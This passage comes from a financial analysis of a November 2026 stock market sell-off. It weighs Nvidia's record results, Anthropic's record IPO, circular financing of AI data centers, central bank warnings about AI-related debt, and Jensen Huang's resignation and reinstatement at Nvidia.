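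Other chip companies fell almost as far. Micron lost 13.9%, Advanced Micro Devices 13.3% and Broadcom 12.1%, and an index of chip stocks fell 10.7%, according to *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by NPR. Among other data center suppliers, Corning, which makes optical products, lost 10.9%, and the energy company Bloom Energy lost 15.3%.

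Accounts differ on how far the losses spread beyond technology. The Associated Press said most other stocks were rising, among them the food company General Mills and the homebuilder Lennar. Xinhua reported that ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors ended lower, with consumer staples the exception. Both can be true, because the sector indexes give more weight to large companies, so losses at a few of them can outweigh gains at many smaller ones. The technology sector fell 7.1%, about twice as much as the next worst.

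Interest rates are unlikely to explain Friday's fall. The yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped from 5.05% at Thursday's close to below 5% on Friday, as investors bought bonds for safety. Lower yields normally help technology shares.

The fall took the S&P 500 into a correction, 11.6% below its level on 6 October, and the Dow followed. The Nasdaq had been in correction since 5 November and was now down 17.9%. Nvidia had lost 47.5% over the same period, according to a chart published with Bomey's Axios article.

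An hour after the close, Bomey wrote that the AI boom had "veered closer to bust" and that Anthropic's record IPO had failed to save the AI trade. He blamed declining confidence, tighter credit and the scandal at Nvidia, but still called Nvidia's earnings report strong. That evening, *Wall Street suffers historic losses as Dow, S&P 500 plunge* (Sinkewicz, 2026) described a sell-off over AI fears that had wiped out the Nasdaq's gains for the year.

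The professionals quoted on Friday disagreed about what had gone wrong. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, told Axios that Anthropic's IPO had become a turning point for sentiment as its shares slid from the open and dragged other AI companies down. The IPO may have made the decline worse, but the order of events makes it doubtful that it was the turning point. Nvidia had been falling since Wednesday morning, a day before Anthropic traded, and the S&P 500 fell in every session that week.

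Michael Antonelli, a market strategist at Baird, told the Associated Press he thought investors were abandoning the idea that AI companies could spend without limit and support the stock market by doing so. He did not think the bull market that began in October 2022 was over. Michael Monaghan of Founder ETFs was less sure that the prices meant anything yet, and told Axios that the market was "selling first and asking questions later".

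### Whether Reuters called the week a pass

On Monday, Reuters wrote about AI jitters ahead of Nvidia's results and Anthropic's IPO, which amounted to saying that two important events were coming. On Tuesday it reported "some relief", a favorable judgment of one revenue forecast made within an hour of the forecast's release. Reuters did not judge the week as a whole a success in any of these reports.

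Thursday's report said investors widely viewed the IPO as "the next high bar to clear for the AI trade", but that it had failed to revive enthusiasm. The word "next" suggests an earlier bar, presumably Nvidia's results. The report does not suggest that the AI trade had cleared that bar either, since it said Nvidia's upbeat forecast had done little to lift sentiment.

On Friday, Reuters broke the story about the SEC's examination of Nvidia's accounts, which was a news report rather than a verdict on the results. A search found no Reuters review written after Friday's close, so this assessment relies on its daily reports.

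Other outlets also praised single events, but none of them called the whole week a pass. The Bull used the phrase "first hurdle", which implies at least one more. In a report carried by NPR, the Associated Press described Anthropic on Friday as "coming off a successful IPO", but later said its debut had "fizzled". "Successful" referred to the offering, in which Anthropic sold a record dollar value of shares at the price it wanted, and "fizzled" to Friday's trading, when the shares fell 8.5% but stayed above $83.

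A separate verdict, on Nvidia's leadership, came five days before the results, so it can't count as a response to them. On 12 November The Information's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, Creating Uncertainty for the AI Sector* said that Huang's exit had rattled one of the foundations of the AI economy. Searches found no Los Angeles Times report on the same uncertainty.

### How much the day of writing mattered

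Reuters offers the clearest comparison, because it described the same $130 billion forecast twice. It wrote on Tuesday that the forecast had brought some relief, and on Thursday that it had done little for sentiment. In between, Nvidia's shares went from a gain of a few percent to a loss of 6.5%. Both descriptions were fair when Reuters published them, because they reported how investors felt, and that had changed by Thursday.

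Judgments about Nvidia's sales changed less. On Wednesday, Oreskovic thought the results showed strong demand, and on Friday Bomey, who was far gloomier about the AI trade, still mentioned runaway demand for Nvidia's chips. No news in those three days reduced the quarter's revenue. A finding by the SEC's inquiry that something was wrong with the accounts would change that, but nobody had reported one by Friday.

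The weekend reviews were written after the week's outcome was known. The German article *Anthropic und Nvidia erschüttern die Wall Street* (2026), published on Sunday 22 November, opens by saying that this should have been the week of AI's triumph, with one of the largest IPOs in history and exceptional growth at Nvidia. That triumph still looked possible on Wednesday morning, and only someone writing after Friday could contrast it with what happened.

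On Monday 23 November, BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026) listed data center spending, the SEC's scrutiny of Nvidia and new limits on chip exports among investors' concerns. It said analysts attributed the fall to a broad reassessment of risk rather than to collapsing earnings, an explanation that fits Nvidia's figures. The summary is less reliable on dates, since it places the start of the Nasdaq's correction in the week of the results.

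BigGo Finance also said that the S&P 500 had typically rebounded sharply after weekly falls of 5% or more. The index was already down 5.1% for the week at Thursday's close, but it fell another 3.7% on Friday.

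## The view that the AI boom passed its tests

The optimistic view of the week rests on Nvidia selling more chips than analysts had expected and Anthropic selling its shares for more than it had first asked. Brady (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is a bellwether—and a warning*, judged the IPO a success as "a vote on the prospects for AI". Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth Management said it might be the "breath of fresh air that the tech trade needed", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* (2026).

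Others who reacted favorably were more guarded. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, quotes Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at TECHnalysis Research, who called the debut "a critical step in reassuring the market" but only a beginning. Hof (2026), in *Anthropic goes public, but is it too late*, thought the IPO had gone almost perfectly and that Nvidia would be fine for some time without Huang, but wondered whether the debut marked the top of the AI trade. All four gave these opinions before Friday's close, so none of them was responding to the worst of the week's losses.

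### Demand for chips and for AI

On Wednesday morning investors took Nvidia's results as good news for the whole industry. Before the market opened, Nebius was up 7%, CoreWeave 5.4% and Broadcom 2.9%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI stocks rally as Nvidia outlook calms demand fears* (2026). Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo, said the results had "bought management time" and reinforced confidence in demand for AI infrastructure. But Chanana thought the next stage of the rally might depend on which companies could turn that demand into lasting profits.

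Nvidia's figures can't settle that, but Anthropic's are more useful because it sells AI to the people and businesses that use it. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and Gulf News reports that much of it came from customers using its models to write computer code. Nvidia's data center revenue roughly doubled over about the same period, so Anthropic's revenue rose from less than 3% of that figure to almost 16%. The comparison is crude, because chips last for years and many other companies earn money from them. Still, one would expect a rise like that if AI's users were starting to pay for the build-out.

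Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing, however. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing 144% the quarter before. Combined with first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, those rates imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. It isn't clear whether demand was weakening or Anthropic lacked the computing power to meet it.

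Anthropic also lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year. Stan attributes much of that to a one-off charge, so the loss is a poor guide to what it costs to run the models. The revenue is good evidence that customers will pay for AI, but it is still unclear whether they will pay enough to cover the cost of computing.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic initially offered 801.4 million shares and its seven co-founders offered 23.6 million, for a total of 825 million, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. By Sunday 15 November, investors had ordered close to seven times that total. On Wednesday evening Anthropic set the price at $83 a share and increased the sale to 980 million shares, Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*.

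| | First terms | Final terms | Change from top of first terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 825 million | 980 million | +19% |
| Price | $70 to $78 | $83 | +6% |
| Money raised | $57.8bn to $64.4bn | $81.3bn | +26% |

About three-quarters of the extra money came from selling more shares, and the rest from the higher price. Increasing both is more impressive than increasing either alone, because a larger supply of shares normally lowers the price. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, or $86.2 billion after its banks sold extra shares. Anthropic's banks had a similar option, which would lift its total to about $93.5 billion if they used it. A group of strategic partners was also due to buy $26 billion of shares privately at $83.

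Optimists especially stressed the timing. By the evening Anthropic set its price, the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest nonfinancial companies, had fallen 13% since early October. Investors paid more anyway, though those who had given up on AI could have ignored the offer and those who expected prices to keep falling could have held out for a discount. *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (Katz, 2026) presented the price the same way.

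This is the best evidence for the optimistic view, but its strength depends on which earlier valuation is used for comparison. Over the summer investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, according to the Financial Times report that Dina cites. At $83 Anthropic was worth about $1.49 trillion, a quarter less. Companies and their banks also often set an initial range they hope to exceed, because a rising price encourages hesitant investors and a falling one scares them off. Demand was clearly stronger than the range allowed for, but that doesn't mean investors valued Anthropic more highly than they had before the sell-off.

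Investors may also have sold other AI shares to buy Anthropic's, as Ellerbroek suspected on Thursday. If so, the IPO is better evidence of a preference for Anthropic than of growing demand for AI shares overall.

### How banks set the price, and why orders run high

Most large American companies set their IPO price through bookbuilding. The company publishes a price range, and its executives present the business to large investors. These investors tell the banks how many shares they want and, if they choose, the most they would pay. The banks collect these requests in an order book. On the last evening, the company and its banks settle on a price at which orders comfortably exceed the shares for sale, and the banks decide how many shares each investor gets.

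Placing an order costs nothing, and investors can usually withdraw one until the price is final. They know that the banks will give them only part of what they ask for. Suppose a fund wants one million shares and expects to receive a seventh of its order. It will ask for seven million. If every fund does the same, and together they want exactly the number of shares on sale, the book will contain orders for seven times that number.

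Anthropic's orders were probably inflated in this way. Seven times 825 million is almost 5.8 billion shares, or nearly a third of the company. At the bottom of the price range they would have cost about $400 billion, five times what the largest IPO on record raised. Investors probably had not set aside that much for one company's shares.

Brady provides a better measure. About 1,200 institutions ordered shares at the final price of $83, and more than half of them received none. These investors had seen the higher price and still wanted to buy, so the shortage of shares was real. But this count doesn't show how much money each institution had to spend, and a fund that joined a crowded deal hoping for a quick profit counts the same as one that planned to hold the shares for years.

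Individual investors got about 15% of the offering, or roughly 147 million shares worth $12 billion at the offer price. Brady describes their demand as the largest for any IPO on record.

### The first day of trading

On Thursday morning, traders expected Anthropic's shares to gain about 25%, judging by contracts that let them bet on the price before the shares began trading. The wider market was rising too, with the Nasdaq Composite up 1.5% just after the open.

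Anthropic's shares began trading shortly before noon at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, which briefly valued the company at about $2 trillion. Semblen gives the day's high as $115. The price then dropped to around $97 within about 30 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. At the close, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion, and the Nasdaq, which had been up 1.5%, was down 2.3%.

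Investors who received shares from the banks were up 17% by the close. Those who paid the opening price had lost 13%, and those who bought at the high had lost almost 16%. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their holdings that day. Their selling may have contributed to the drop, though nobody has reported how much they sold.

A first-day rise can reflect an offer price that was too low as well as investors' confidence in the company. Banks usually aim for a price somewhat below what they think investors will pay. The discount rewards large investors for revealing how much they want the shares, and it lowers the risk of an embarrassing fall below the offer price. It also compensates less-informed investors, who tend to receive plenty of shares in bad offerings, which better-informed funds avoid, and few in good ones. Without a discount, they would lose money on average and stop taking part.

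Anthropic's rise from $83 to $97.17 a share gave buyers a gain of about $13.9 billion on 980 million shares, which the sellers did not receive. Hof thought that a 17% rise was high enough to count as a success without leaving "an excessive amount of money on the table". That seems fair as a percentage, since rises of this size are common in American IPOs, but the dollar amount was more than Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

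So some of the 17% was a discount the banks had built in. It is harder to explain away how the shares held most of their value on a day when both main indexes lost at least 2%. On Friday the shares fell but stayed above $83, so Anthropic passed the usual test for an IPO in its first two sessions.

Scarcity also supported the price. Anthropic was the first of the leading model developers to list, and the offering covered only about 5% of its roughly 18 billion shares. Investors who wanted to own a company devoted to AI models had no other option on the stock market. Sam Altman, chief executive of rival OpenAI, said that week that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply, according to Stan. Altman would benefit if that were true, because OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. That listing would also reduce the shortage.

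Analysts outside the banks that sold the shares were mostly favorable. Needham recommended buying and set a price target of $150. Five analysts recommended buying, and their price targets averaged about $116, 40% above the offer price and 19% above Thursday's close. A sixth analyst, Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global, gave neither a rating nor a target.

Some investors stayed away, and the IPO price doesn't reflect their views. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the opening valuation was "too rich for our tastes" given how much was unknown about the size of Anthropic's market and its protection from competitors. Ken Fisher, founder of Fisher Investments, advised people to think twice, because better chances to buy often come long after a company lists. Callie Cox of Plancorp called the debut an important barometer of investors' appetite for AI, but warned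 that popular IPOs rarely do well straight away. SpaceX, which listed in June, ended its first day of trading worth $2.1 trillion and had since slipped to about $1.95 trillion, still above its offer valuation of $1.77 trillion.

### The valuation argument

Some optimists thought the falling prices had made AI shares cheap. Lerner's comparison supported them, since technology shares traded at 17 times forecast profit and the S&P 500 at 18. 樊 reports that Lerner's firm, Truist Wealth, advised clients to hold more in large American companies than a standard portfolio would, and to add smaller companies as protection in case investors moved away from the large ones.

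Nvidia's own ratio had fallen further. Its adjusted profit for the quarter was $2.68 a share, which comes to $10.72 over a year if the next three quarters are the same. Dividing the share price by that figure gives

- before the results, on Tuesday: $156.14 ÷ $10.72 = 14.6
- at Friday's close: $125.53 ÷ $10.72 = 11.7

The ratio fell only because the share price did, since both calculations use the same profit. At Friday's close, a year's profit per share was 8.5% of the share price, while ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5%.

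This calculation assumes no growth, but Nvidia expected to grow a great deal. Its forecast for fiscal 2028 implied revenue of about $741 billion. If it kept half of that as profit, a little less than the 56% it kept in the latest quarter, it would earn roughly $15.40 on each of its approximately 24.1 billion shares. Friday's price was only about eight times that.

However, companies in cyclical industries often look cheapest just before their profits collapse. When customers are buying heavily and supply is short, profit per share soars. Investors who expect a slump won't pay the usual price for that profit, so the ratio of price to profit falls, then jumps once profits drop. If Nvidia's yearly profit halved to $5.36 a share, Friday's price would be 23 times profit, more expensive than the S&P 500. Chipmakers have been through many such cycles. Nvidia could face another because its customers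 buy chips as long-term investments, which they can postpone when money is tight.

Optimists reply that the figures show no sign of a peak yet. Before the results, JPMorgan's asset management arm said that the AI investment cycle was continuing, and expected profit growth to spread from suppliers of computing power to users such as cloud companies. Nvidia then raised its growth forecast, and still thought that component shortages were limiting its sales more than a lack of orders was.

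Nvidia's yearly profit could also fall by 35%, to about $7 a share, before the share price of $125.53 reached 18 times earnings, the ratio Lerner gave for the wider market. This is a stronger reply than the growth forecast because it doesn't depend on Nvidia being right about the future, though investors still have to believe that the profits already reported are sound and that a fall would stop at about a third.

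Chip orders may overstate demand, as orders for IPO shares can. Buyers who expect to receive only part of what they request have an incentive to ask for more. If cloud companies have done this with scarce chips, some of those orders could disappear as soon as supply improves. Nobody has shown that they did, but a long queue of customers doesn't rule it out.

Professional investors drew different conclusions from low prices. BlackRock had cut its short-term recommendation on American shares from overweight (holding more than a standard portfolio does) to neutral. It still recommended chipmakers, data centers and power suppliers, and was not pessimistic about AI in the long run.

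Brady also distinguished between the technology and the shares, using Cisco as a warning. Cisco, which makes internet equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company during the dot-com boom. Its annual revenue is now three times what it was in fiscal 2000, but its market value is a third below its March 2000 peak. Investors therefore pay nearly 80% less for each dollar of Cisco's sales than they did then. Nvidia's ratio of 12 leaves less room for a fall that large, provided its profits last. Anthropic lacks that protection, because its market value at Thursday's close was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

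Investors who bought Nvidia or other stocks in its industry at Friday's prices soon had some relief. The Nasdaq was up 6.9% late on Monday 23 November, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026). Huang's reinstatement as chief executive triggered the rise, while Nvidia's reported profits had not changed since Friday.

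## The view that the week exposed an AI bubble

People who see an AI bubble accept Nvidia's report that customers bought $107.6 billion of its data center products in three months, but they doubt that those products will earn back what they cost.

Few professionals said outright that the week had exposed a bubble, though several made parts of the argument. Antonelli of Baird thought investors were abandoning the idea that AI companies could spend without limit. Ann-Katrin Petersen, who heads BlackRock's market strategy for Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Eastern Europe, wrote in Moneycab's *BlackRock Marktausblick* (2026) that solid results and a successful IPO had failed to calm investors. Petersen didn't say there was a bubble, but thought the burden of proof for AI investment had risen and blamed the turbulence partly on doubts about how soon the money would pay off.

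### What would count as a bubble

A share price is in a bubble if it is higher than the company's future profits can justify. Spending can also be in a bubble, if companies put more into data centers than the data centers will ever earn. Either can happen without the other. Cloud companies could spend too much on chips while Nvidia's shares were reasonably priced, and investors could pay too much for shares in AI companies even if those companies earned good returns on what they built.

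The claim about spending is easier to test, because the required income can be calculated. If a company spends an amount C on equipment that lasts n years, and needs a yearly return of r on its money, the equipment must bring in

yearly income = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

after electricity, staff and other running costs. At a return of 8%, $100 of equipment that lasts five years must bring in about $25 a year. If it lasts ten years, $15 is enough. To call the spending a bubble is to predict that customers will pay less than this. A fall in share prices shows that investors have become more pessimistic about the future, but they may be wrong.

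### How the money reaches Nvidia

Much of the money passes through several companies before and after Nvidia is paid:

1. A large technology company signs a lease on a planned data center, and the developer uses the lease to borrow money for construction.
2. A cloud company pays Nvidia for the chips out of its profits, or by borrowing or selling shares.
3. An AI developer rents the computing power. It pays partly with its customers' money and partly with money from investors.
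4. The AI developer's customers must eventually pay enough to replace the investors' money, before investors stop providing it.

Nvidia's record quarter would look much the same whether or not the spending was wise, because Nvidia has its revenue by the second step and nobody knows whether the investment has paid off until the fourth.

If funding tightens too early, AI developers have to rent less computing power. Cloud companies then earn less, struggle to refinance their loans, and postpone chip orders. Used chips lose value, which hurts lenders who accepted them as collateral. Nvidia might not notice until later, because it already has orders to fill.

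Borrowing has become a much larger part of this process. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the total for all of 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that such debt's share of new investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% this year.

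The Fed also compared the build-out with the telecommunications boom of the 1990s, and thought the pace of investment might soon exceed it. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the Fed noted that the biggest cloud companies, unlike the telecommunications companies, brought in enough cash to limit their borrowing, at least until this year. Amazon's plunging free cash flow in October suggests that this protection is weakening.

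### The gap between investment and revenue

In August The Wall Street Journal wrote of a "$1.5 trillion question" that Nvidia's earnings couldn't answer. Parekh describes it as the still-widening gap between AI investment and AI revenue, without explaining how the Journal arrived at the number. A rough version of the comparison can start from the investment that Kress expected from the five largest cloud companies. At a return of 8%, they would need the following income after running costs:

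| Year of investment | Amount | Yearly income needed if assets last 5 years | If assets last 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $800bn | $200bn | $119bn |
| 2027 | $1,300bn | $326bn | $194bn |
| Both years | $2,100bn | $526bn | $313bn |

The truth probably lies between the two columns, because buildings last much longer than chips.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion equals a yearly rate of $68 billion. OpenAI's yearly rate had passed $40 billion by August, according to Parekh. Together the two leading developers were taking in about $108 billion a year, between a fifth and a third of the income that two years of investment would need.

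This comparison is unfair to the cloud companies because they have many other customers and also use AI in their own products, such as search and advertising. It is also generous to them, because the $108 billion is the developers' revenue, which has to cover their other costs too. Adding the cloud companies' AI sales to the total would count some of the money twice, once when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays for its computing.

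Such a gap is normal early in a large construction project, since the spending comes before the revenue. The developers' revenue would have to grow to between three and five times its present level to match the table. Anthropic's grew twelvefold in a year, and OpenAI's roughly doubled in the first eight months of 2026. Growth like that would close the gap within about two years if investment stopped rising, but companies plan to keep increasing it. *科技股大抛售后，“全球最大资管”转向看涨美股* (董, 2026) cites a BlackRock estimate that companies including Alphabet, Meta and Amazon will invest nearly $6 trillion between 2025 and 2030, three times what was first expected. With Anthropic's growth already slowing, the bubble argument is stronger for the investment planned for later years than for what companies have already built.

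There is also limited evidence so far that the businesses buying AI are making money from it. Excluding AI suppliers, BlackRock counted 26 companies in the S&P 500, about 5% of the index, that had reported material financial gains from using AI, according to 金融界's *贝莱德“掉头”看多美股！抄的是科技股这波回调？* (2026). BlackRock took the low number as a sign that adoption was at an early stage, which is plausible, but it could just as easily mean that the benefits are small.

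BlackRock also expected the returns from AI to shift from the companies that build it to the companies that use it. Cheap or freely available models could save their users a lot of money without earning much for the developers. The investors who paid for the data centers could then lose money even though AI had succeeded as a technology.

### Circular financing

Nvidia has helped some customers pay for its chips, a practice critics call circular financing. One such customer is CoreWeave. It disclosed in an SEC filing in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to buy, through April 2032, any computing capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion. In January 2026, Nvidia, which was already CoreWeave's main chip supplier, also bought $2 billion of its shares at $87.20 each.

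These sums are small compared with the cost of the chips. At Kress's figure of $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, $2 billion would equip a twentieth of a gigawatt. The promise to buy spare capacity is worth less than $1 billion a year on average.

The larger effect comes through lenders. Lending to CoreWeave is less risky if Nvidia will pay for unused capacity, so CoreWeave can borrow more, or more cheaply, and spend the money on chips. A fairly small promise from Nvidia can therefore support much larger sales.

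Chip designers also guarantee that chips used as security for a loan will keep a certain value, according to 樊's account of the Fed's document. Chip designers or large cloud companies often invest in the borrower too. The Fed warned that these companies could therefore lose far more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. Nvidia would lose sales as its customers ran short of money, and might also have to pay their lenders.

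Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked, "How dependent is the entire AI trade on Nvidia's support?" Nvidia's total guarantees stood at about $118 billion in November, according to Parekh, slightly more than its revenue for the record quarter. It had also taken part in a record 129 venture capital deals in 2026, which made up 27% of such deals worldwide by value. Analysts at UBS estimated that a retreat by Nvidia could take $50 billion or more out of the market. $50 billion is about 12% of Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2027, so most of its sales don't appear to depend directly on its own money. Some of its other sales may depend on that money indirectly, because other lenders could pull back if Nvidia did.

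Kress had answered the criticism in August, when she told analysts that some people would call the arrangements circular, but "We see it differently", as Parekh reports. Her reason may have been that AI developers were growing faster than their credit could support, as she said on the same call. Carmakers lend to people who want a car but can't pay for it all at once, and nobody takes the loan as proof that they don't want the car. On this view, Nvidia is doing much the same for young companies with plenty of customers but little credit history.

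The comparison works as long as the borrower has income from somewhere else, as Anthropic does from the businesses that pay for its models. A neocloud is in a weaker position if its main customer is an AI developer that depends on investors' money, and an outsider can't easily tell how many of Nvidia's customers are like that. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) made a similar point, warning that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". That difficulty makes Nvidia's sales weaker evidence that demand is sound, but it doesn't show that the demand is false.

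In November Kress said that Nvidia's guarantees would start only after a neocloud had raised its own capital, and that some wouldn't "exist anymore" if projects ran late or failed to find more financing. These limits protect Nvidia's shareholders, but they also mean that Nvidia's support could disappear at the same time as other lenders', when the neoclouds would need it most.

### Bank exposure and hidden commitments

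The largest American bank holding companies had "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to AI and its suppliers, according to the Fed's November report, which Lichtenberg quotes. The total covers technology companies, utilities, data center developers, private credit funds (which make loans in place of banks) and special purpose entities (companies set up to own one project and borrow against it).

The figure is much larger than banks could plausibly lose, because it includes exposure to technology companies that would probably repay their loans even if AI disappointed them, and to utilities with many other customers. The Fed still considered the banking system sound, and 樊 reports that banks' capital, which absorbs losses, was close to record levels by the regulators' measure.

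High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold most of the riskier debt, the parts of data center loans that would take losses first. *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that loosely regulated private credit was funding AI. Banks could still lose money indirectly, because they lend to some of these funds.

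The Fed also counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle don't report as debt on their balance sheets. Over $1 trillion of this is leases on property the companies haven't started using. More than $2 trillion is guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer must pay even if it no longer wants the product. Fed governor Michael Barr expected the same companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The commitments are almost four times that amount, but the Fed cautioned that the two aren't directly comparable. Many of the payments are years away, and the companies may never have to pay on some of the guarantees.

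Barr cited the report in a speech on 16 November, the day before Nvidia's results. Barr said the lack of clear information "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because investors can't tell who will bear the losses. That reasonably explains why the week's selling spread so quickly, since investors who couldn't find out which companies depended on Nvidia's guarantees had a reason to sell all of them.

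The warnings describe conditions in which a bubble could do serious damage, but they don't show that the week exposed one. The Fed's data ended on 28 October, before Huang resigned. The Fed surveyed 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms in September and October, and 87% already named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

On 26 November, after the week had ended, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said it was making stress more likely to spread. But the Bank also judged that spillovers between markets had so far been limited. If the funding for AI had begun to fail in the week of Nvidia's results, lenders would probably have been in more trouble by the time the report was published.

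### BlackRock's cut to neutral

BlackRock's decision to stop recommending extra holdings of American shares is weaker support for the bubble view than it first appears. *BlackRock shifts to US Treasuries, cuts stocks to neutral as yields climb* (Sunil, 2026) reported the cut on 13 October, five weeks before Nvidia's results, and linked it to rising bond yields and volatile markets. According to 董, Wei Li, the firm's chief global investment strategist, later gave similar reasons: government bonds were paying attractive yields, and investors' expectations of interest rate rises might have been "too extreme". An investor could accept these reasons and still think AI shares were fairly priced.

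BlackRock was also buying shares elsewhere in its business. On 16 November, EconoTimes' *BlackRock Lifts Equity Overweight to 3% in $300 Billion-Plus Model Portfolios* (2026) reported that the firm had raised the equity overweight in its model portfolios, meaning the amount held in shares above the benchmark level, from 1% to 3%.

On 1 December the firm went back to recommending extra American shares. Li said it was a good time to return because prices had corrected since October and investors had reduced their borrowing. The firm remained careful about AI spending, and Li wanted evidence of new revenue and higher productivity. She also wanted the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments to stabilize, because AI companies increasingly need to borrow. These are sensible tests for a bubble, and the firm's decision to recommend more shares ten days later suggests it did not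 think the week had settled the question.

### Whether a fall on good news shows a bubble

Nvidia's shares fell despite record results, and the simplest argument for a bubble is that the price must have depended on something less solid than results. But rising interest rates, selling to repay loans, and doubts about a company's management or accounts can also cause such a fall, and all of these were present in November. The fall is evidence of a bubble only to the extent that it would have been less likely without one.

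Nvidia also beat expectations in August, when The Wall Street Journal was already asking its $1.5 trillion question, yet the shares rose and ended a run of seven daily losses, according to Parekh. The gap between investment and revenue can't by itself explain why investors sold in November, so something must have changed since August. Someone who believes in the bubble could reply that confidence always breaks eventually and the immediate cause hardly matters. That may be true, but if the theory fits both the rise in August and the fall in November, neither is much evidence for it.

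The selling was also broad. Only about 6% of companies in the S&P 500 gained over the week, Moneycab reports, and most of the others don't make chips or run data centers. This looks more like investors reducing risk in general than a judgment on AI alone. Broad selling doesn't rule out an AI bubble, though, because AI investment has supported economic growth and a collapse in that investment would hurt many other businesses.

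Anthropic's IPO is harder to reconcile with the bubble view. When investors lose faith in a boom, they usually avoid the companies whose profits are furthest away. Anthropic had reported a huge loss for the year so far, and its offer price was about 22 times its annualized revenue. Nvidia was highly profitable and much cheaper. Yet in the middle of the week, institutions competed for Anthropic's shares at the raised price while Nvidia's shares were falling.

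One possible answer is that large IPOs are a feature of bubbles, because owners like to sell when buyers are overpaying. SpaceX's listing near the top of the chip rally in June fits that pattern. Strong demand for shares would then not be reassuring. But this explains why Anthropic would want to sell, not why so many investors still wanted to buy after six weeks of losses on AI shares.

Another answer is that the bubble was in chips and data centers, and that investors were moving their money to the companies that sell AI to its users. This fits the week's prices better. But Anthropic needs computing power, so much of the money it raises will soon go to data centers. It was due to raise about $105 billion, including the private sale to strategic partners. Kress said that 70% of AI companies' venture funding goes to computing. If Anthropic spends the same share, cloud companies and chipmakers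 will receive more than $70 billion.

Funding was therefore still available to the largest AI developers in the week said to have exposed a bubble. Smaller borrowers such as the neoclouds, the customers that relied most on Nvidia's help, were under more pressure.

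## The view that the trouble was Nvidia's own

Investors could believe every figure Nvidia published on 17 November and still think the company was worth less, because they no longer trusted its leadership or its accounts. On this view, the fall in its shares reflected doubts about Nvidia rather than about demand for AI, which the record quarter showed was strong.

Share prices in the week before the results support this view. Nvidia fell more than 13% that week, when Huang resigned, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 3.5%. Nvidia's fall reduced the index's gain, so the other stocks in it must have risen more than 3.5% on average. That would be strange if investors had been giving up on AI as a whole.

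### From the board's inquiry to Huang's return

Nvidia's independent directors opened an inquiry into Huang on Sunday 8 November and hired outside lawyers to run it, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. Huang admitted that day to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner. US officials reportedly suspect the former executive of spying for China, which China denies. On 11 November The New York Times reported that Huang had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who worked directly under him.

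The board had stood behind Huang on Sunday, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026). On Thursday 12 November Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the finance chief, also became interim chief executive, so she held both jobs whose holders must certify a US company's quarterly report. Harvey Jones, who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became Nvidia's first chair. The board began searching for a permanent chief executive.

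According to *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call* (Duffy and Towfighi, 2026), Jones said on the 17 November call that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. But President Donald Trump said he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back", and Huang held a series of discussions with the board.

On Monday 23 November, six days after the call, the directors voted unanimously to give Huang all three posts back. Nvidia said the board was satisfied with his candor and his ability to lead, and that input from senior US government officials had made it confident he posed no national security risk. Jones remained chair and the inquiry continued. The board also set up a committee on national security and export controls, and Nvidia began looking for a chief compliance officer.

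Investors who sold on 18, 19 and 20 November didn't know that Huang would return. They saw an interim chief executive, no successor, and a board that had just ruled out the quickest way to end the uncertainty.

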